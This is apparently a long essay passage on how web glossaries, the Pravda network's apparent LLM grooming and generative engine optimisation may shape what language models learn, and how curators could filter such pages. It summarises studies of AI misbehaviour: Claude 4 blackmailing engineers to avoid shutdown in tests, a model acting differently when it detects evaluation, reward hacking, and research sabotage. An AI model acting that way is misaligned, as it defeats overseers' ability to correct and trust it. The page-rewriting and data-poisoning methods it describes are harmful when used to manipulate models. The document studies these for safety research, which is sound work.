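The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources and apparently have very few human readers. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, suggested that the network might be aimed at the crawlers that collect training data, which it called "LLM grooming".

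The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Seven of the chatbots cited articles from the network, which suggests that they had searched the web. The citations don't show what the chatbots had learned in training.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked websites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. Those references appeared mostly where reputable outlets had published little about the claim, so the researchers blame these data voids and see little evidence of successful grooming.

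The two percentages aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, and in some prompts it treated a claim as true or asked for an article supporting it. One would expect such prompts to produce a higher rate whether or not anyone had manipulated the training data.

Switching off search would help here, as with bixonimania. If a chatbot still repeats a false claim but doesn't produce equally false claims that the network never published, training is the better explanation. A void could still have contributed, because a lack of opposing text matters in training too. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare claims that reputable outlets covered heavily with claims they ignored.

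### The commercial motive

Companies that want chatbots to mention them have a reason to exploit data voids. The business of winning these mentions is called generative engine optimisation or AI search optimisation, and some of the specimen glossaries described earlier are part of it. Controlled research is a better guide to whether it works than the many success stories vendors publish.

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of rewriting a web page to make a chatbot's answer draw on it more. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages and measured its share of the answer, giving more weight to text near the beginning. An unaltered page had an average share of 19.3 percent. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 percent, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2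 percent.

An authoritative tone raised the share much less, to 21.3 percent, and unusual words raised it only to 20.5 percent. These results come from an old model, but they fit the earlier finding that a description of a method influences models more than a bare claim does.

However, the pages in this experiment competed with four others on the same question. A company that coins its own term may have no competitors. If only one page defines "drellance", a chatbot that looks up the word has to use that page, however badly written, or report that it found nothing better. The company still has to get people to ask about the word. It could use the word in sales presentations, conference talks and job advertisements. Customers might then ask a chatbot what it means and get the company's own definition, perhaps with a recommendation for its product.

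This motive depends on retrieval and would exist even if no model ever learned a term from a glossary. It encourages companies to publish more definition pages, some of which will end up in pretraining corpora.

### Terms that nobody asks about

Bixonimania became known because its inventor kept asking chatbots about it, and vegetative electron microscopy because readers noticed the strange phrase in scientific papers. Most terms in private glossaries get no such attention. Journalists have no story when chatbots don't repeat an invented term, so the recorded cases can't be used to estimate how often chatbots repeat a glossary's terms.

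These cases are also a poor guide to the obscure terms that models have learned. Suppose a model had learned the drellance entry and judged some conversations slightly differently because of it. Users who had never heard the word wouldn't know to ask about it, and the model might never use it, so the model would look exactly like one that had learned nothing from the entry.

A chatbot can still bring up a term when nobody asks for it by name. Chatbots sometimes mentioned bixonimania when people asked about sore eyes. Similarly, a user might ask why a chatbot keeps giving in to bad arguments, and a search might return the drellance glossary. How often that happens depends partly on how often people ask about the glossary's subject and how many better pages discuss it. Chatbots that flatter their users are a popular subject, so the glossary would compete with far more pages there than in a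 search for "drellance".

Researchers could test directly for learned terms by drawing 500 coinages from glossaries in Common Crawl and pairing each with a made-up control built from similar parts. They would ask several models to define all 1,000 terms with search off. Graders who didn't know which terms were controls would compare each answer with the glossary definition of the coinage or, for a control, of its paired coinage. If the real coinages scored no higher than the controls, the models would probably have been guessing. A higher score would provide the first good estimate of how many obscure terms models learn, although it would measure only whether models can define them.

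## What models learn about AI and themselves from text about AI

Besides defining a word, the drellance entry describes chatbots as prone to giving in during long conversations. A model that trains on this entry will usually become a chatbot itself, so the description could lead it to behave that way even if it never learns the word. The description could also affect the model's self-conception, meaning its statements and assumptions about what it is. The premise that learned terms change a model's output or behavior matters most here because several of the specimen glossaries are about AI.

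In March 2025, AI safety researcher Alex Turner called this kind of effect "self-fulfilling misalignment". An AI system is misaligned if it acts on aims that its developers and users would reject. The web contains many stories and warnings about such systems. Turner hypothesises that a model trained on this text may learn to expect AI to misbehave, and may then misbehave when developers have it play the part of an AI assistant. Most of his proposed remedies change the training data, for instance by adding text about AI systems that behave well.

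### Pretraining on different amounts of text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this hypothesis, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-weight models on roughly 550 billion tokens each and varied the text about AI. The first model had ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed documents about AI and about hostile intelligent machines, which made up 9.3 percent of the main pretraining data. The third had the ordinary text plus generated documents, about 1 percent of all tokens, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and chose badly. The fourth had the same mix, except that the AI systems in the generated documents chose well.

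The generated documents were research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, but apparently not glossaries. Each scenario had an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind, which is within the range of 2,000 to 10,000 at which planted beliefs usually emerged in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier.

To score the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a situation and offers it two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned action always offers something useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown. The team asked each question in four formats, with the answers in both orders, and counted how often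 each model chose the misaligned action.

The generated documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to new situations. The last column of the table gives the rates after identical post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

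| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The fall from 45 to 31 percent is the best evidence that ordinary web text about AI affects a model's choices. But the filter removed almost a tenth of the corpus, including plain technical writing, so the comparison doesn't show which texts were responsible. Adding positive documents worked far better than removing negative ones. Many of the positive documents described an AI that considered the misaligned action and rejected it, and a model trained on little text about AI would rarely have encountered such examples.

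Post-training narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one with added positive documents to 25 percentage points. Unexpectedly, the model with added negative documents ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. If so, a glossary of chatbot faults could do some good.

Timing also mattered. In another version, the team added negative documents only in the final billion tokens of pretraining, where they made up half the text. That model chose the misaligned action 74 percent of the time before post-training and 43 percent afterwards, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for why the same kind of text helped in one case and harmed in the other.

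They then trained the finished models further on harmless material, about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels. But the positive documents did not protect the models against training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which made all four broadly misaligned.

These results come from small models that chose between two written options, and the team had the resources for only one run per condition. Even the late version used about 500 million tokens of generated documents, 2,500 times as many as the 200-page glossary imagined earlier.

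The style of the documents may also have mattered. Misalignment fell much less when the team replaced them with fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. The successful documents resembled short, dense blog posts about AI behaviour, and a glossary entry is at least as dense. But the successful documents also described situations like those in the test, which could explain the difference just as well.

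### Whether post-training matters more

In line with Turner's hypothesis, critics warned that publishing AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI system deceives its developers, could help bring about what it described. Its writers reply in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining is only "a minority influence" on a model's values. They note that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. They also expect the balance to shift further towards post-training as developers use more reinforcement learning on hard problems.

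Their main experimental evidence is a 2025 study by Hu and others at Anthropic, who trained Claude on documents reporting that Claude often cheats on its tasks. The model then cheated more, but every kind of post-training that addressed its behaviour greatly reduced the cheating. The researchers had also added the documents by fine-tuning, where text has more influence than in pretraining.

In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this largely to gaps in its safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the tests had the model work by itself with tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging research, it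 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AI systems behaving well. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

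The direction of the later training may explain why the two Anthropic results differ. In Hu's experiment, post-training worked against what the documents described, while in the newer one it worked towards the same goal as the documents. Later training may therefore weaken the effect of a definition that conflicts with a developer's aims. This could happen with drellance, because a developer who trains against flattery would also be training against drellance without using the word.

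The data from Tice and colleagues also partly support the reply. They tested two ordinary open models, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which chose the misaligned action 8 and 13 percent of the time with the same instruction. Neither model was trained on the special positive documents, yet both did about as well as the model that was. The models differed in too many other ways to show that post-training was the reason, but the special documents clearly aren't the only way to get a low rate.

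It seems too strong to say that post-training simply overrides what a model learned about AI in pretraining. The AI Futures Project's reply is more convincing on the practical point that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean", since the experiments that changed behaviour used much more text. The reply mentions one possible exception, text about a specific model that a later model might identify with. A glossary that defined "Claude" could therefore affect Claude more than one that defined "AI system".

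### When a description applies to the model itself

A model can learn that chatbots give in to pressure without treating this as a fact about itself. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one account of how a model comes to apply such claims to itself. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many people and characters. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the assistant. On this view, a statement about the assistant is evidence about how that character behaves, whether the statement comes from an example conversation or an encyclopedia article.

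Two experiments show that a model can learn a behavior from text that describes it. In the first, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it used German, though it had trained on no examples of Pangolin doing so. In the second, researchers trained Llama Nemotron on documents reporting that Llama Nemotron adds a certain kind of note to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added such notes when it could detect that it was being evaluated.

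In both cases, text alone changed a model's behavior. But in the first, the model had to be told to be Pangolin, and in the second, the text used the model's own name. "Drellance is a chatbot's growing tendency" includes no such instruction or name, so the model would have to connect "chatbot" with itself.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to build this connection from the start. They added short first-person reflections to about 10 percent of the documents in a pretraining corpus. Each was an assessment of the document against a written set of values, placed after a marker for the assistant. The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and some not at all, but all had the same post-training.

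Models trained with reflections from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest in a set of moral dilemmas. The others, including those with late reflections, ranked learning and creativity highest. Models with early reflections also made risky choices less often than those with late ones, by about 4 percentage points in a smaller set of models and 19 in the larger set. Tice and colleagues had found that adding positive documents late in training gave most of their benefit. The two teams used different documents and tests, so it is hard to say whether early text generally has a special influence.

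Post-training still had to link the assistant to the character in the reflections. The benefits shrank when Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers in post-training instead of answers written in that character's voice. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers found that models trained on documents about the constitution answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. A glossary might change a model's answers about AI in general without changing its answers about itself. This would be a smaller effect, but users who asked how chatbots behave would still get the glossary's account.

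### Borrowed names and stock phrases

Models sometimes give another company's name when users ask who made them. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collects early cases, such as Google's Gemini-Pro, which identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named a different developer, most often OpenAI. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI" as its maker. The models in *STEMMA* (2026) that misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

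When models misidentify themselves, they tend to use the names that appear most often in text about chatbots, which suggests that they pick these names up in training. But they may learn them from conversations with other chatbots, which developers sometimes use as training data and users also post online. A model that trains on thousands of replies beginning "As a model made by OpenAI" learns the phrase from repeated use rather than from a definition.

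Some of the ways models describe themselves come from text about people. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute these answers to the human characters in pretraining data, since developers would have no reason to train a model to claim that it wears a blazer.

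Models also learn phrases from fiction and commentary about AI. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a famous example from writing about AI risk. The opening words all but presupposed a secret goal, so this isn't evidence that the model had one. It does show that a stock example written by a few people can become the model's default way to complete a description of itself. By then, the paperclip example had spread through many books, articles and jokes, unlike the terms in a private glossary.

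### When the meaning of a term changes conduct

The closest thing to an experiment on redefinition concerns "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in training by cheating on the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to reward hack became misaligned in other ways too. Ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in chats, but not when it worked on tasks by itself. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers used documents resembling pretraining text to break the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

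The documents changed what reward hacking implied about whoever did it, without needing to change which acts counted as reward hacking. A page that redefined "honesty" could work in a similar way if it led a model to treat some misleading answers as acceptable. The worrying reading of the premise is therefore possible in principle. But the model in this experiment had already learned to cheat, and the documents only affected what else followed from the cheating.

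A model's description of itself can also affect how another model behaves. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that became misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art. Researchers trained an unaltered GPT-4.1 on that model's statements about itself. The second model became misaligned too, mainly when acting as an agent, while statements from an ordinary GPT-4.1 had no such effect. The misalignment may have spread through subtle statistical patterns in the statements rather than their content. Models can pass on traits this way even when the text seems unrelated, and a glossary written by a person wouldn't contain those patterns.

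### Descriptions that developers write

Developers now write descriptions of their own models and train the models on them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude and write that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, some of which helps the model learn what the document contains. Marks and colleagues suggest that the constitution also helps to constitute Claude, because it describes a kind of character missing from earlier writing about AI.

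*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests how such descriptions affect what a model learns from examples. The researchers wrote two explanations for the same set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One was that the model values affordable things, and the other was that it values American things. They trained one model on documents about the first explanation and another on documents about the second, then gave both models identical examples of the preferences. The first model went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

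The examples were ambiguous, and the documents determined how each model generalised from them. This may be the most plausible way for a learned definition to affect what a model does. Developers can't demonstrate the right behaviour in every case, so a model's concepts help determine what it does in cases the examples don't cover. If a model had learned an unusual sense of "honesty", examples of honest answers could teach it something slightly different from what the developer meant.

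Li and colleagues also tested documents about how a model should respond to the threat of replacement. Combining 41 million tokens of these documents with examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced the rate nearly as much, although the second model eventually did about as well without the documents when it was given enough examples that included written reasoning.

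Other teams have used related methods. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes training assistants on their own written reflections about their character, which strengthened the intended traits. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* started from a short list of traits, tried the approach on Gemini 3 Flash, and found that the later training on chats made the traits robust.

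A private glossary is at a disadvantage compared with all of this, because only the developer can turn one description into millions of tokens, place them late in training, and follow them with examples that match the description.

### Users who write for later models

Some chatbot users have tried to influence later models. From about April 2025, people, mostly users of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, posted manifestos on Reddit credited jointly to themselves and a chatbot persona. Some of the manifestos were openly meant for the training data of future models. The personas often had mystical interests and shared a vocabulary that included "spiral", "recursion" and "flame". Users also exchanged "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out such a persona in a new chat, and "spores", which are files meant to preserve a particular persona.

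The best-known evidence comes from one observer who searched Reddit by hand, recorded 115 cases, and roughly guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands in total. The search shows that the posts exist, but not how common they are among ChatGPT's users, because the observer went looking for them. Full conversations were rarely available, so we often can't tell whether the user or the chatbot introduced a word. Users who read the same forums could also have copied the jargon from each other.

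Nobody has shown that a later model learned the vocabulary from these posts. Finding the same themes in a new model wouldn't prove it. Claude 4 models also drifted into spiritual language in long conversations with each other, but Anthropic released them in May 2025, too soon for them to have learned much from posts that mostly began that April. A better test would be to ask later models, with search off, for the special meaning of "spore" and of some control words the personas never used.

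Models are still more likely to learn this vocabulary than the terms in most private glossaries, because many people used the words, mostly without calling anything canonical, in posts that explain, disagree with and reply to each other.

### Whether AI needs new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) makes a serious argument for coining words for AI. It starts from the premise that models divide up the world differently from people, a difference that familiar words can hide. For example, researchers who found a part of a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the network's concept probably wasn't quite the human one.

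Machine concepts can also be useful to people. Researchers extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Chess players have short names for ideas such as forks and pins, which let them discuss a game without describing every position in full. Hewitt and colleagues think people will need similar names for concepts inside language models, to understand the models and to give them precise instructions.

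One objection to coining new words is that a longer description in ordinary words would do just as well. Proponents reply that people could manage without the word "house", but would have to describe a house every time and couldn't form words like "houseboat". Another objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Proponents expect the concepts to diverge once models surpass people, since people can't yet have concepts for things they don't know how to do.

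The argument for coining new terms is strongest where existing words clearly fail. Many copies of a chatbot can run at once, and it may keep no memory between conversations. Few characters in books are like that. A model that describes itself in human terms will get some of this wrong, as in the blazer example. The argument is weaker for many coinages. For example, "late-conversation agreement" conveys most of the meaning of "drellance".

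The need for new words doesn't give anyone authority to define them. Hewitt and colleagues count a new word as successful only if people use it, which requires it to be specific enough to inform and general enough to come up often. In trials similar to the neologism-learning experiment described earlier, they also checked whether using new words changed a model's output. An author who only publishes a definition has neither got people to use the word nor checked whether it changes a model's output.

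### An experiment with glossary pages

None of these studies tested glossary pages specifically. They used generated articles, stories, reflections or conversations, usually in very large amounts. An experiment on glossaries should include sober entries as well as strange ones. For example, Envisioning's private glossary has a page on the *Persona Selection Model* that credits the theory to its authors and summarises it plainly. An entry like this might be accurate, and it could also influence what a model says about itself.

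The experiment could start from the ordinary model that Tice and colleagues pretrained, before its post-training. Researchers would train several copies on another billion tokens, varying only the text in the table, and then give every copy the same post-training.

| Copy | Added text |
|---|---|
| Control | 200 glossary pages about beekeeping |
| Glossary | 200 pages that each define one AI term, including drellance |
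| Reversed glossary | The same terms with opposite claims, so that drellance is a growing tendency to resist pressure |
| Plain description | The same claims as the glossary, without its new words |
| Large dose | 2,000 varied documents for each term |
| Reversed large dose | The same number of documents with the opposite claims |

Comparing the glossary with its reversed version would show whether the content of the definitions matters, and comparing it with the plain description would show whether the terms themselves add anything. Some of the terms should be redefinitions, such as one that calls any answer "honest" if it follows the user's instructions. The reversed page for that term would make the standard for honesty stricter than usual.

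To test self-description, the researchers would ask each copy what it is, how chatbots behave in long conversations, and how it behaves in them. Graders who didn't know which copy had answered would look for the glossary's claims as well as its words. Asking separately about chatbots and about "you" would reveal the gap that Anthropic found between a model's answers about Claude and its answers about itself.

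The test of conduct would have a simulated user insist on a false claim over thirty messages without giving any new argument. In a second set of conversations, the user would give good evidence for a true claim that the model had rejected. A model that gave in more often only in the first set would be showing more drellance, while one that gave in more often in both might just have become more agreeable. The test for "honesty" would have a user request a misleading product description, again without mentioning the glossary.

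The researchers would need roughly 1,400 conversations per copy to detect a rise from 30 to 35 percent in how often a model gives in. They would also have to repeat the training several times with the documents in a different order, because a five-point difference in a single run could be due to chance. This should be affordable. Tice and colleagues estimate that a full run of 550 billion tokens with post-training costs about $35,000. Each copy would need only the last billion tokens and the post-training, which would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars in computing at the same rate.

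The 200 single pages would probably change very little. The larger set, with 2,000 documents per term, would be more likely to change how a model describes chatbots, and might change how it acts. The direction is hard to predict, because negative text lowered misalignment in one case and raised it in another. If the larger set didn't change how the model acts, there would be little reason to worry about a glossary with one page per term.

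## How definitional text could be curated

A developer who wanted to handle private glossaries differently from other web pages would first have to find them. Current pipelines sort pages by subject, style and quality, but an unreviewed definition can look the same as a reviewed one on all three.

### What current labels can detect

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes WebOrganizer, a tool that labels every page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as "Tutorial" or "News Article". The tool's instructions list glossaries as an example of "Structured Data", alongside tables, datasheets and JSON files, rather than giving them their own format.

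The tool could also assign the drellance glossary to other formats. "Knowledge Article" is for neutral writing from a moderated platform or a reputable source, but the tool can only estimate reputation from the page's address and text. "About (Org.)" is for an organisation's description of itself. According to the instructions for that format, such pages can resemble knowledge articles while being unverified and self-promotional, as some company glossaries are.

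The table gives each format's share of a 200-billion-token corpus, before and after two of the quality classifiers described earlier chose the best-scoring pages.

| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Structured Data | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| About (Org.) | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

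FineWeb-Edu roughly quadruples the share of knowledge articles but barely raises the share of structured data. Neither classifier uses the format labels, so the label itself doesn't help a glossary pass the filter. But the features that make a page look like a knowledge article do seem to help, which fits the classifiers' tendency to favor Wikipedia's style.

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* attaches twelve kinds of label to each document. One set of page types has a "Reference / Encyclopedic / Educational" label, with Wikipedia as an example, so Wikipedia and a private glossary could easily share a label. Another label covers technical correctness, and "precise definitions" count in a page's favour, although an author can also define an invented word precisely. Labelling the whole dataset took about 90,000 GPU-hours, and developers can now select pages with a short query.

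Some pipelines use a language model to grade pages directly. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for one such grader. Linguistic quality counts for 40 percent of the score, knowledge value for 40 percent, and safety and reliability together for 20 percent. A page loses marks for reliability if it contains blatant misinformation or pseudoscience, but the instructions don't cover whether anyone else uses its terms. If the grader applied the weights literally, a well-written glossary could get nothing for reliability and still score 4 out of 5.

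The grader would probably never read the glossary, because the method grades fewer than 10 percent of the texts. It groups similar texts, grades up to 100 from each group, and keeps the whole group if the average is at least 3. It discards the group if the average is 1 or lower, and otherwise splits it and repeats the process. The drellance page could get in because the other texts in its group score well. The same method might help with curation. If private glossaries formed their own group, curators could use 100 grades to decide whether to keep them all, provided that the grading instructions covered adoption.

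### Giving definition pages their own weight

A developer could add "definition page" to WebOrganizer's 24 page formats and include more or less of it in the training data. Finding the pages should be feasible. WebOrganizer's small classifier agreed with the large model it was trained to imitate on 91.8 percent of pages where the large model was confident about the format, and on 80.5 percent for the format with the lowest agreement. However, a definition page can be a medical dictionary or a private glossary, and it is often hard to tell which from the text.

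Choosing the weight is harder. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of formats, fitted a program that predicts benchmark results from the mixture, and used it to search for the best mixture. Training the tiny models took only about 360 GPU-hours. The resulting mixture cut structured data from 2.1 to 1.4 percent and raised tutorials from 3.6 to 20.3 percent. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained on this mixture averaged 53.4 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6 percent for the original mixture. Rebalancing topics as well raised the average to 54.6 percent.

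The search optimized for two benchmarks, a broad exam and a test about everyday situations. Neither would detect a change in how a model uses the word "agent". A weight chosen this way reflects how much glossaries help with exam questions, so a developer worried about vocabulary would need a test more like the one for drellance described earlier.

A lower weight would also affect legal glossaries, medical dictionaries and word lists for small languages, where one page may hold the only written definition of a term. Halving the weight of such a page means an even chance that the model never trains on it.

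### Merging copies

Developers already remove copies, and a stricter version would stop an author from multiplying one definition. A common method, MinHash, compares pages by the short word sequences they contain. Let s be the number of sequences two pages share, divided by the number that appear in either. With the settings in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, the chance of matching a pair is:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^9)^14

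For s = 0.9, this is 99.9 percent. It falls to 44 percent for s = 0.7 and to under 3 percent for s = 0.5. The method would catch a copy of the drellance glossary with a new banner but miss a thoroughly reworded copy.

The dataset combines 101 crawls, and its developers removed exact copies across all of them but near-copies only within each crawl. If an author changed "version 1.0" to "version 1.1" between crawls, the dataset could include the same definition twice. Comparing near-copies across crawls would catch these duplicates but take more computing power.

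Merging copies also destroys some evidence of adoption. If forty universities reprint a standard definition, only one page remains, the same number as for the drellance glossary. Before deleting the extra copies, a developer could record how many separate owners had published the text.

### Requiring independent use

A more direct approach is to measure adoption. For every term on a definition page, the developer would search the corpus for other pages that contain it, merge the copies, and group the sites that share an owner. A model would then discard pages that merely quote or link to the definition and check that the rest use the term in the defined sense. Let U be the number of owners left, not counting the author. The chance of keeping the definition page could then be:

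P(keep) = min(1, (U + 1) / 10)

A page whose term nobody else uses has a one in ten chance of staying, and a page whose term has nine independent users always stays. These thresholds are arbitrary, and none of the pipelines described so far includes such a test.

The following example uses invented counts for a crawl in June 2026 to compare "prompt injection", "negation neglect" and "drellance". The second is a real research term, introduced that May in *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) for cases in which models trained on documents that flag a claim as false come to treat the claim as true. For drellance, the example assumes the author's network of 20 sites imagined earlier.

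| Term | Pages found | After merging copies | Owners | U | Chance of keeping a definition page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 50,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
| Negation neglect | 40 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 20% |
| Drellance | 60 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 10% |

The test easily separates prompt injection from drellance, and the author's 20 sites don't help him. But it barely separates drellance from negation neglect, which names an experimental result that other researchers can check. Most pages about negation neglect copy the abstract or link to it, which is expected a month after publication. Prompt injection would have scored no better on the day Simon Willison named it.

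A rule against unadopted terms also removes new science. It favours incumbents too, since journalists may adopt a word from OpenAI within a day, while a doctoral student's better word could take years to catch on. Common terms already have more pages in the corpus, so weighting by adoption counts their popularity twice.

The cap in the formula partly addresses this, because it treats a term with nine users the same as one with five thousand. A better reply is that the rule could apply only to glossaries presented as authoritative, which would keep the paper on negation neglect and Willison's blog post in the corpus. However, some researchers publish glossaries of their own new terms, and a classifier would sometimes mistake a paper for a glossary.

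Defenders of the rule can also point out that the delay is temporary. Developers build new corpora, a useful term gains users, and chatbots can look it up in the meantime. This argument is weaker for a small field or language, where a good term may never find nine independent users.

A single page probably teaches a model very little, so removing it would lose little but would also do little to protect the model. The rule would matter mainly for networks of sites, where most of its effect would come from grouping pages by owner.

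Grouping by owner is also the hardest step. In the WebOrganizer corpus, about 18,500 site names had more than 1,000 documents each, while 14.7 million had fewer. There are too many small sites for people to investigate who runs each one, so a program would have to guess from shared designs, links and registration records.

A correct count of independent uses can still mislead. The journal article that cited bixonimania would have counted as an independent use of a fake disease. A page that redefines "honesty" could get the highest score if the program counted the word without checking its meaning. The score therefore seems better suited to flagging pages for review than to deleting them automatically.

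### Labelling the source

A developer could keep a glossary in the training data and label it with its source, a method called metadata conditioning. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the name of the website, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", before each document for the first 90 percent of pretraining. They left the label out of the loss, so the model could use it without having to predict it. They dropped the labels for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them.

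*Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the appeal with a simple formula. Without a label, the model has to infer the source f from the text so far:

p(next token | text) = the sum, over sources f, of p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

The last factor depends on the text, which the glossary's author controls. If the author writes like Wikipedia, the model treats Wikipedia as a more likely source. With a label, f is given and that factor drops out, so imitating a style no longer changes which source the model infers.

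Labels affect how well models perform. Gao and colleagues' model, which has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on labelled text, averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text averaged 55.7 percent and needed 50 percent more text to catch up. On a set of commonsense questions, the labelled model scored 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the name of a trivia site and 53.6 percent when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

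In another of their tests, the model did just as well on the benchmarks when they replaced each site's name with a random string. The label only had to show which documents belonged together, not convey the site's reputation. Anything the model learns about a source's reliability must therefore come from the documents that share its label, much as in implicit meta-learning. A glossary with a handful of pages gives it almost no evidence to learn from.

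A shared label, such as "unreviewed definitions", would give thousands of glossaries a common record. The evidence on broad labels is discouraging, at least for training speed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up training, while topic, format and quality labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then found that finer quality scores helped about as much as addresses. A model trained with either on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats still made no difference.

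The aim here, however, is to keep a private sense of "honesty" apart from the ordinary one, and a label might help a model do that even if it saves no computing power. The closest evidence comes from *MAPLE* (2026), which tested news questions whose correct answers depend on location. Keeping source information during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of supplying it with the question.

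Labels add little computation, but they can make a model worse at completing short prompts. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sentences from artificial grammars, giving some models labels that showed which rules had produced each sentence. They then gave the models the start of a sentence without a label. Given five tokens, a model trained without labels finished the sentence grammatically 81 percent of the time, while the one trained with the most detailed labels never did. Given 25 tokens, both succeeded a little over 80 percent of the time.

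This could matter for definitions, because a prompt like "What is drellance?" is short. Higuchi and colleagues hid the labels in half of their training examples but had no final stage without labels, which may have made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues included such a stage, but they mostly tested their model on long prompts, each containing five worked examples.

Labels can also help trace an answer to its source. *DebugLM* (2026) describes models trained to name the dataset behind each answer. One model named the right dataset about 96 percent of the time, on average, across five datasets. A separate small classifier did slightly better, at 98 percent. Telling five datasets apart is far easier than telling millions of websites apart. Still, a chatbot that could mark a definition as coming from "unreviewed glossaries" would restore the warning that training had removed.

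Adding a written warning to the page itself may not work, although it looks simpler. Because of negation neglect, models can learn a claim as true even when the text says it is false, and a note that nobody has reviewed a definition is a much milder warning.

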